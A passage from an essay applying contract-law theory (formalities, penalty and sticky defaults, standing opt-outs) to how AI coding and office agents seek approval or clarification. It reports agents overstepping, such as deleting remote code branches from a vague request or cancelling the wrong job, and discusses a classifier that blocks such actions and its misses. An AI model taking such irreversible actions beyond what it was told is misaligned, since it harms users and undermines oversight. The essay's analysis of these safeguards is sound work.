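Even the successful revisions may have changed more than the checkers thought. Three of them replaced a duty to do something with a prohibition. A soup recipe neither opposes nor condones torture, so the judges can easily agree that it complies with a rule against condoning torture. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the new rules requiring less.

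Neither remedy relies on the rule's author to correct it. He and colleagues compare the rewriting to a legislature amending an unclear statute, but in their study a model rewrote the rules, and Anthropic, which wrote the originals, had no part in it. The seven checkers could judge whether the new wording meant the same as the old, but not whether either version expressed what Anthropic wanted. All 12 readings could agree on a result that the rule's author would reject, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a match with the author's intent.

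Their measure of disagreement could still help a developer correct a rule. The developer could review the conversations that divide the judges most evenly, decide what the rule should require in each, and rewrite it. Until then, the model could follow the reading whose mistakes the developer is more likely to hear about. Users may complain if the model wrongly refuses to discuss a medicine, for example, but someone whose address it wrongly reveals may never learn where the information came from. However, a popular model could refuse thousands of people with legitimate questions about medicines before the developer changed the rule. Elhauge's third condition would then favour testing the rule on recorded conversations before the model uses it with real people.

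## Legal formalities and confirmation prompts

Suppose the sales manager's agent shows her a list of old customer records and she replies, "fine, get rid of them." She may be authorizing a permanent deletion, or just agreeing that the records are a nuisance. Lawmakers face the same problem with promises and wills, so they often require a particular form, such as a signature in front of witnesses, before a statement has legal effect. AI developers do something similar when they make an agent wait for a person to press "approve".

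### What formalities do

In his 1941 article "Consideration and Form", the legal philosopher Lon Fuller identified three functions of formalities, which Kennedy (2000) summarizes in *From the Will Theory to the Principle of Private Autonomy*. The evidentiary function is to provide good evidence of what people agreed. The cautionary function is to make people think carefully before they commit themselves. The channeling function is to draw a clear line between promises that courts will enforce and promises that they won't, so that people who want a legal effect have a recognized way to get it, and people who don't want one know what to avoid.

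A witnessed will serves all three functions. Mann Lawyers' *A Look at Ontario's Substantial Compliance Clause for Wills* (2023) lists the province's requirements for a formal will. The person making it must sign at the end, or acknowledge her signature, before at least two witnesses who are present at the same time, and the witnesses must then sign in her presence. They can later testify that the signature is genuine, and having to gather them makes it hard to sign on impulse. The ceremony also distinguishes a will from a letter in which someone says she might leave her house to a nephew.

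For centuries, people could make a promise binding by putting it in writing and attaching a wax seal. Courts enforced a sealed promise to make a gift, but not an unsealed one. Fuller explains the difference in a passage reprinted in Open Casebook's *Formalism in Our Law of Contracts*. Some objections to enforcing promises of gifts concern how they are made, because people often promise on impulse and witnesses may lie about what they heard. A seal addresses these objections, but not the objection that such promises matter too little to society to be worth a court's time.

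A seal can only caution people who know what it means. The textbook chapter *Consideration and Form*, which shares Fuller's title, notes that the seal has lost much of its solemnity and that few people outside the legal profession are likely to understand its effect. Several US states still allow more time to sue on a sealed contract, according to *The Formality of Contractual Obligation*. Someone who signs a sealed contract in one of these states may therefore be open to a lawsuit for longer than they realize.

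The English Parliament passed the Statute of Frauds in 1677, mainly to address a problem of evidence. The statute required a signed document for several kinds of contract, including sales of land and promises to pay someone else's debts, so that nobody could win a case by lying about a conversation. The UCC section behind the zero-quantity rule descends from it.

### When people miss the form

Kennedy notes that people who don't use a required form suffer "the sanction of nullity", however clear their intentions. The sanction works as a penalty default because it gives anyone who wants her promise or will to be valid a reason to complete the form.

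The penalty also falls on people who meant what they wrote but made a mistake. Under the traditional rule described in *Mistakes and Curative Doctrines*, a will with one witness instead of the required two fails, often against the clear wishes of the person who made it. Suppose a woman leaves her house to the friend who nursed her, but only one witness signs. If she has no other will, the house may go to a brother she hasn't seen for decades. If nobody notices the mistake until after her death, the penalty can't make her correct it, and the loss falls on the friend, who may never have seen the will.

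Fuller suggested asking whether the circumstances already serve the purpose of a formality. According to Kennedy, Fuller thought courts could enforce a written guarantee of a debt in a business setting even if the guarantor received nothing in return, because people in business rarely write such guarantees casually.

Reformers have applied similar reasoning to wills. In 1975, the legal scholar John Langbein proposed that courts accept wills that substantially comply with the formalities. He later preferred a harmless-error rule, which lets a court uphold a defective will if there is strong evidence that the deceased intended it as a will. The Uniform Probate Code, a model statute for US states, includes a harmless-error rule, but only a minority of states have adopted one.

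South African courts can also "condone" wills that don't meet the formalities, but Schoeman-Malan, Du Toit and colleagues find that courts still struggle to decide what counts as a document, what the person must have intended, and whether she must first have substantially complied with the formalities. Families may have to go to court to find out whether a will can be condoned. The possibility of condonation probably doesn't make people much more careless, though, since few would plan to make their relatives go through a lawsuit.

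### Making a default easy or hard to replace

A formality that people must use to replace a default is an altering rule. In *Regulating Opt-Out* (2012), Ayres argues that replacing a default should usually be easy. He wants judges who reject one side's reading of a contract to tell future parties which words would have secured that reading. In a 1921 case about a builder who had installed the wrong brand of pipe, Judge Cardozo wrote that parties could make payment depend on perfect work by using "apt and certain words", but he didn't say what those words were.

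If a default is too easy to replace, people may replace it by mistake. A buyer can sign away the warranty of merchantability without noticing the clause, which is why the UCC requires a written exclusion to be conspicuous. Ayres points out that this requirement is for the buyer's benefit, since a lawsuit will draw the judge's attention to the clause even if it is in small type.

Ayres compares altering rules with the windows in which a computer asks, "Are you sure you want to delete this file?" In his model, the extra step is worthwhile if

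mistaken changes prevented × cost of each > extra effort + wanted changes deterred × cost of each.

If people can easily undo a mistake, the left-hand side is small. Ayres noticed that Microsoft Windows asked people to confirm before they moved a file to the recycle bin, from which they could retrieve it, but not before they saved over an old version of a document, which they couldn't get back.

Lawmakers may also make a default difficult to replace on purpose, because replacing it would harm outsiders or people who don't understand what they are giving up. Ayres calls this a sticky default. In one of his examples, 100 pairs of parties would all like to replace a default. Eighty of the pairs would gain $5 each and the other 20 would gain $100 each, but every replacement costs outsiders $20. The total benefit depends on how much it costs to replace the default:

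| Cost of replacing the default | Pairs that replace it | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All 100 | $400 |
| $5.01 | 20 | $1,499.80 |
| $100.01 | None | $0 |

The middle cost deters the 80 pairs whose gain is smaller than the harm they would do. A $20 tax would deter the same pairs without wasting anyone's effort, but not every lawmaker can impose taxes.

A penalty default, unlike a sticky one, should be easy to replace. An agent that won't delete records until the manager defines "old" should therefore make it easy for her to supply a definition. If the deletion could also harm customers who have no say in it, some extra difficulty is justified.

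### What agents hold for approval

OpenAI designed Operator, a web-browsing agent it released in January 2025, to ask for approval before placing an order or sending an email. Anthropic's Claude Code asked much more often. By default, it asked before running commands or modifying files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. It might ask before deleting a database and also before creating an empty folder.

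People accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August. Most commands are safe and a careful reader would approve them too, so the high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people were careless. By contrast, the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Plans give people more to disagree with, and people probably see fewer of them.

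An experiment provides better evidence of habituation. Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 testers to do coding tasks without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

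The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest, for instance by working faster. But even the early figure is low for a safeguard that relies on people reading what they approve.

Such a decline can make prompts a waste of time. Suppose that ten of every 1,000 commands are dangerous, the damage from each would take an hour to fix, and each prompt takes 5 seconds to answer. Prompting for every command takes 83 minutes in total. A person who catches 17% of the dangerous commands saves 102 minutes, so the prompts are just worth having, but a person who catches 5% saves only 30 minutes. If the agent asked only about the 50 riskiest commands, and these included all ten dangerous ones, the prompts would take about 4 minutes and be worthwhile even for a person who catches 5%.

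### Handing the decision to another model

Anthropic responded by taking most of these decisions away from users. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its paid individual and team plans have started in auto mode, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another default. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps. OpenAI's Codex has an Auto-review mode.

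In auto mode, Claude can read files and edit those in the project folder without a check. A separate classifier model reviews riskier actions, such as running system commands or changing files elsewhere. It blocks actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. Claude then looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the manual prompts return.

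The classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Anthropic gives an example based on a real incident, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" of code and it tried to delete branches on a remote server. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user might have meant only the branches on her own computer. In another example, which auto mode would also block, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name.

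This is close to declining to guess. Anthropic's aim is to prevent damage, but the rule also gives users a reason to be specific.

The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it would have allowed. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so some of the gap may reflect different users or tasks.

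In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or done as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Fuller's channeling function addresses this problem, because without a recognized signal, someone has to decide whether loose words amount to consent.

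Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Some users already divide the work this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all his own coding but switches out of it when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, so that he can check each review himself.

### A click or a typed date

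A one-click approval serves the channeling function best because it gives the manager a clear way to authorize the deletion, which the agent can distinguish from complaints about the records.

A user's click on a confirmation prompt is evidence that the command was on her screen, but not that she understood it. If 1% of commands are dangerous, and she approves every safe command and 95% of the dangerous ones, her approval lowers the chance that a command is dangerous only from 1% to 0.95%. Her approval is therefore almost no evidence that the command is safe.

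Clicking to confirm does the least to make people cautious. Ayres warned in 2012 that people who delete many files learn to click "delete" and hit "enter" by reflex. He expected borrowers who have to initial a mortgage in 50 places to rush through the initialing in the same way. He quotes Microsoft's advice to software designers, "Make confirmations require thought." Microsoft suggested, for example, labeling a button "Uninstall anyway" instead of "Uninstall" to hint that there was a reason to stop.

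People have to think more about a term when they must write it out. Ayres cites a French ordinance on marine insurance that made clauses departing from the usual law valid only if they were handwritten. He suggests that websites could make customers retype an important clause.

The manager's agent could ask her to complete the sentence "Delete customers whose last purchase was before ...". If she types "1 January 2019", that is better evidence of what she means than a click, because she stated the date herself. Typing it also makes her think about the date and gives the agent the information it was missing. If the agent instead displays a date for her to copy, she has to slow down, but the agent learns only that she didn't object. By the tenth such request, she may be copying dates as automatically as she used to click.

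Anthropic's experiment tested only prompts that people approve or refuse, so it doesn't show whether typed answers would be more reliable. People also make typing errors, such as adding a zero to a price. The agent can guard against these by showing what the user's answer would do, such as deleting 4,112 records, 37 of them for customers with valid guarantees.

The extra typing is worthwhile only for actions that are hard to reverse. For other actions, Ayres recommends an "undo" command, which makes mistakes easier to fix but not less likely. It helps only if the user notices the mistake in time. He reports that customers rarely use their legal right to cancel a purchase during a cooling-off period.

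The agent also must decide how strictly to enforce the form. If the manager ignores the blank and writes, "everyone who last bought before 2019, go ahead", she has given both the date and the authorization, and the agent should accept them. If she writes "looks good", it should ask for the date again. Strictness does less harm here than with a will, because she can correct the omission in a few seconds once the agent points it out.

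## Standard-form opt-outs and standing instructions not to ask

The sales manager could avoid typing dates and approving lists by adding a standing instruction to her agent's settings: "Never ask, use your judgement." It would apply to every later task. Businesses do something similar when they print the same clause in all their contracts. They replace a default once and stop thinking about it, so the default no longer prompts them to reveal information about a particular deal.

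### The same clause in every contract

Ayres and Gertner use the example of Federal Express, whose standard form limits its liability for a parcel unless the sender declares a higher value and pays extra. Suppose a lawmaker made carriers liable for every loss from a late parcel, hoping that unreliable carriers would reveal themselves by asking for a limit. Reliable carriers would want a limit too, and each carrier could print one on all its forms, so customers would learn nothing from it.

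Senders still disclose the value of each parcel because the form has a blank for it. A standard form stops a default from forcing disclosure only if nobody has to fill in details of the particular deal.

Suppose a trade association gives all hundred shippers an order form that has no blank to fill in and makes the carrier liable for every loss instead of capping damages. The ninety low-loss shippers and the ten high-loss ones now send identical orders. The carrier can't tell them apart, so the total cost rises from 290 to 390, the same as under full liability.

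A clause that favours the carrier can do as much harm. Section 2-719 of the UCC lets the parties to a sale exclude consequential damages, such as lost profits, unless the exclusion is unconscionable. If carriers excluded these damages in all their contracts and refused to discuss it, the ten high-loss shippers would have no way to buy extra care, and the total would again be 390.

Ayres quotes the UCC's sample sentence for excluding implied warranties of fitness: "There are no warranties which extend beyond the description on the face hereof." Suppose half of all sellers have shoddy goods, and that 80% of those sellers and 20% of the others exclude the warranty. A buyer who sees the exclusion should raise her estimate of the chance that the goods are shoddy from 50% to 80%. If every seller copies the sentence, her estimate should stay at 50%.

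### Why insurers keep unclear wording

Courts that read an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer expect it to write a clearer one. Boardman finds that some insurers clarify the exclusion, some rewrite the policy to include the cover that the court granted, and some change nothing. She says that substantial numbers do each, but that nobody has measured how many.

For example, insurers kept using the term "tangible property" after courts disagreed about whether it covers electronic data. In 2001, a federal appeals court complained that insurers were still using a phrase that parties had litigated for thirty years.

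An insurer can have good reason to leave a clause's wording alone. Once a court has interpreted the clause, the insurer knows what it means in court and can set premiums accordingly. A new version might also be ambiguous, or the court might reject the exclusion however it is worded. Judges often remark that the insurer could easily have written a clearer clause, but they don't provide the wording.

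A company can also easily pass the penalty on to its customers. Suppose an insurer has 100,000 customers, and each year 100 of them suffer a $10,000 loss that an unclear clause seems to exclude. Ninety read the clause and give up. Ten sue and win, which costs the insurer $100,000, or $1 per customer, plus legal fees. The insurer can add this to all its customers' premiums, including those of the ninety who gave up, without losing business, because its competitors often use the same wording and face the same lawsuits.

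In this case the rule makes customers less well informed. The insurer now knows that courts will read the clause as providing cover, while a customer who reads it still thinks she has none. If the insurer adds the cover to the policy instead, customers know they are covered, but they may be paying for something most of them didn't want.

A clearer policy helps only people who read it. Boardman doubts that many read it when they buy, but she points out that they can still read it after a loss, when they want to know whether to claim. She thinks the rule may do more harm than good, though she accepts that this depends on how often insurers respond in each way.

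This weakens a remedy for AI that insurance law seemed to offer. If every provider had to pay for records its agent wrongly deleted, providers might improve the questions their agents ask, or they might all raise subscription prices by a dollar.

### Why people keep terms they dislike

People often keep a default even when they would gain from replacing it. Omri Ben-Shahar and John Pottow argue in *On the Stickiness of Default Rules* (2006) that people do this partly because an unusual proposal alarms the other side. Takeo Sakai (坂井, 2009) summarizes their paper for Japanese labour lawyers in *任意規定や雇用慣行の在り方が労働契約に与える影響*.

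Ben-Shahar and Pottow build on an example by the economist Kathryn Spier, in which an athlete would accept a lower salary for a contract that pays him if he is injured. If such clauses are rare, the team may take his request as a sign that he is prone to injury. Ben-Shahar and Pottow reverse the example. When injury clauses are standard and a player offers to give his up, the team may worry that he doesn't intend to play hard, though the offer could also suggest that he is unusually robust. The team prefers the risks it knows, so even a generous offer can count against him.

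In the shipping example, a high-loss shipper saves 10 by speaking. If the carrier found the request odd and raised its price by more than 10, she would stay silent.

Ben-Shahar and Pottow expect the effect to reinforce itself, because the fewer people replace a default, the stranger replacing it looks. A mild penalty default may therefore fail, while a severe one may lead enough people to replace it that the request becomes normal and others can make it without arousing suspicion.

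Their evidence is weaker than their theory. They compared California and Virginia. In both states, employers can by default dismiss staff without giving a reason, but the courts interpret employment contracts differently. If one state's law suited employers and staff better, fewer employers there should have replaced the default. They found no difference between the states. Sakai cautions that the data are limited and thinks the theory is more valuable.

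Demott (2011) reports in *Investing in Work* that most non-union employment contracts in the United States keep the rule that either side can end the job at any time, but that chief executives of the largest public companies almost always replace it with terms that make dismissal without good cause expensive. This fits the idea that a common request is safe to make, although chief executives also have more bargaining power than most employees.

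Lawyers' habits explain some gaps in contracts better than suspicion does. Nyarko's *Stickiness and Incomplete Contracts* (2019) studied half a million important contracts that companies had reported to the US securities regulator. More than half didn't say which court would hear a dispute. The omission can be expensive. Sprint, a telephone company, had left this clause out of agreements with its regional partners, who then sued in both Delaware and Illinois to stop a merger. Sprint eventually ended the litigation by buying eight of its ten partners, one of them for $4.3 billion.

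Whether a contract had the clause depended almost entirely on the template of the law firm that wrote the first draft. For example, the consulting company Huron bought three businesses in 2007. Each seller had a different law firm, but Huron used the same one for all three deals, and none of the contracts had the clause.

Nyarko looked at clients who had to change law firms because theirs collapsed, and found no sign that clients had been choosing firms whose templates suited them. Firms also didn't revise their templates when the law on where companies can be sued changed. If even these lawyers don't respond to a default, a court can't infer much about their clients from what a contract says or leaves out.

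A manager may keep a setting simply because it is already there, even though she needn't worry that her assistant will think less of her for an unusual request. Korobkin's *Inertia and Contract Negotiation* (1998) argues that people treat a default almost as something they own.

### "Never ask, use your judgement"

A standing instruction not to ask can come from the manager, her employer, or the operator that built the product. If the operator gives it to every user's agent, it works like a clause in a standard-form contract. It shows that the operator wants fewer interruptions, but not that this manager would rather lose records than answer a question. A line she copied from a colleague's settings, as lawyers copy a template, doesn't show that either. But if she wrote "stop asking me about fonts" after the third question about fonts, the agent has learned her own preference.

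Telling an agent not to ask questions is also different from letting it act without approval. Claude Code has an option with "dangerously" in its name that skips every permission prompt. Choosing it lets the agent act without approval but doesn't forbid it to ask what the user means. In Ji and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 still often asked questions with approval prompts switched off.

Banning questions hurts some models more than others. In Zhang and colleagues' telecom tasks, GPT-6 Astra gained almost six times as much from asking as GPT-4.1 did. A company that banned questions when it used GPT-4.1 would therefore lose far more by keeping the ban after switching to Astra, and nothing would prompt it to reconsider.

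Simulated users answered the questions in that test, so the ban would do less harm with real people who often don't reply. The test also doesn't show whether the ban makes an agent more careful to avoid permanent damage or just makes it guess more.

### Whether the agent should obey

The best reason to obey an instruction not to ask is that the manager has chosen to risk a wrong guess rather than be interrupted. She knows how much an interruption disturbs her, and if a wrong guess would waste only her own time, that choice is hers to make. An agent that asks anyway is deciding for itself what she "really" wants, which OpenAI warns against. Courts likewise enforce a commercial buyer's agreement to bear her own lost profits without requiring proof that she foresaw the particular loss.

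On the other hand, she gave the instruction before she knew about this gap. She may have been thinking of fonts and file names when she wrote "never ask", months before the agent had access to the customer database. Company law has a similar problem with the clauses many companies have adopted to free their directors from paying damages for carelessness. In the 2006 symposium, Tamar Frankel's article argued that courts should limit these clauses to the circumstances that existed and the information shareholders had when they voted (summarized in Florida State University Law Review's *Volume 33, Number 3*).

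Frankel's limit would make a standing instruction useless if taken literally. The manager wants the instruction to cover questions she hasn't thought of, since she could have answered the others in advance. The agent shouldn't ignore it whenever she didn't foresee a question, but it can consider how far the possible harm exceeds anything she had reason to expect.

She may also not have known what she was giving up. In *Rethinking Nudge*, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021) point out that people may opt out of a default without learning what it does if learning takes effort, and call this "uninformed opt-out". A user who has been asked only trivial questions could easily turn off all questions without realizing that some protect her data.

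Companies may encourage opt-outs. In *When Nudges Fail*, Willis examined a US rule that leaves bank customers without certain overdraft cover unless they choose it. Banks earn fees from overdrafts and could systematically undermine the rule, and the customers who opted out of the default may have been those it would have helped most. An AI operator that wants its product to seem effortless has a similar motive to turn off clarifying questions. The operator's choice shouldn't count as the manager's consent, especially if she can't see the setting.

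The manager also cannot consent for customers who may lose their guarantees. Contract law restricts some waivers more than others. Under section 2-719, excluding damages for injuries caused by consumer goods is presumptively unconscionable, but excluding damages for commercial losses is not.

The agent should therefore treat "never ask" as a preference about interruptions, not as permission to do permanent damage. It can fully respect the instruction by leaving the records alone, finishing everything else and saying in its final report what it left undone. If she has written "never ask, and delete whatever you think is old", she has also given permission to delete. The agent should then delete records that only she would miss, but keep those that customers may need.

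### Expiry, exceptions and stated assumptions

An exception for actions that are hard to undo preserves most of what she wanted from the instruction. Suppose 300 of her tasks each year are unclear, and take the figures from the earlier example: a question takes 3 minutes and leaves a 2% chance of error, a guess is wrong 10% of the time, and a mistake wastes 5 minutes if she can undo it and 200 if she can't. The table shows the minutes she loses in a year:

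| | 30 tasks are hard to undo | 60 tasks are hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| The agent always asks | 1,047 | 1,164 |
| The agent never asks | 735 | 1,320 |
| The agent asks only if a mistake would be hard to undo | 345 | 540 |

She was right to prefer "never ask" to constant questions with 30 such tasks, but with 60 it is the worst of the three options. The exception for actions that are hard to undo is best in both cases, and it doesn't require her to notice that her work has changed. But the agent must recognize which actions are hard to undo, and an email is easy to overlook because it destroys nothing, even though she can't unsend it.

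An expiry date covers changes that an exception would miss, such as a model becoming much better at asking questions. But if the agent asks her to renew the instruction every month, she'll soon click "renew" as automatically as people approve commands. It makes more sense for the instruction to lapse when something relevant changes, such as when the agent gains access to a new database or the operator replaces the model. The agent can then tell her what has changed and ask once whether she still wants no questions.

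The agent can also give the manager a list of the assumptions it made. This doesn't interrupt her, so almost any ban on questions would allow it. The list does little to prevent mistakes, because a busy manager may not read it carefully, just as she may not read her insurance policy carefully. But as with the policy, she can go back to it when something goes wrong. If a customer calls about a missing guarantee, she can see from the list that the agent took "old" to mean inactive for three years, and change that before the next deletion.

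The manager could also use a standing instruction to answer questions in advance instead of banning them. Cotton traders do this with the Southern Mill Rules, which, Ayres notes, define "for prompt shipment" as within fourteen business days of the sale. The manager could write, "'Old records' means the copies in the previous database." The agent would then not need to ask or guess what the phrase means, at least until the company moves to another database and the phrase becomes ambiguous again.
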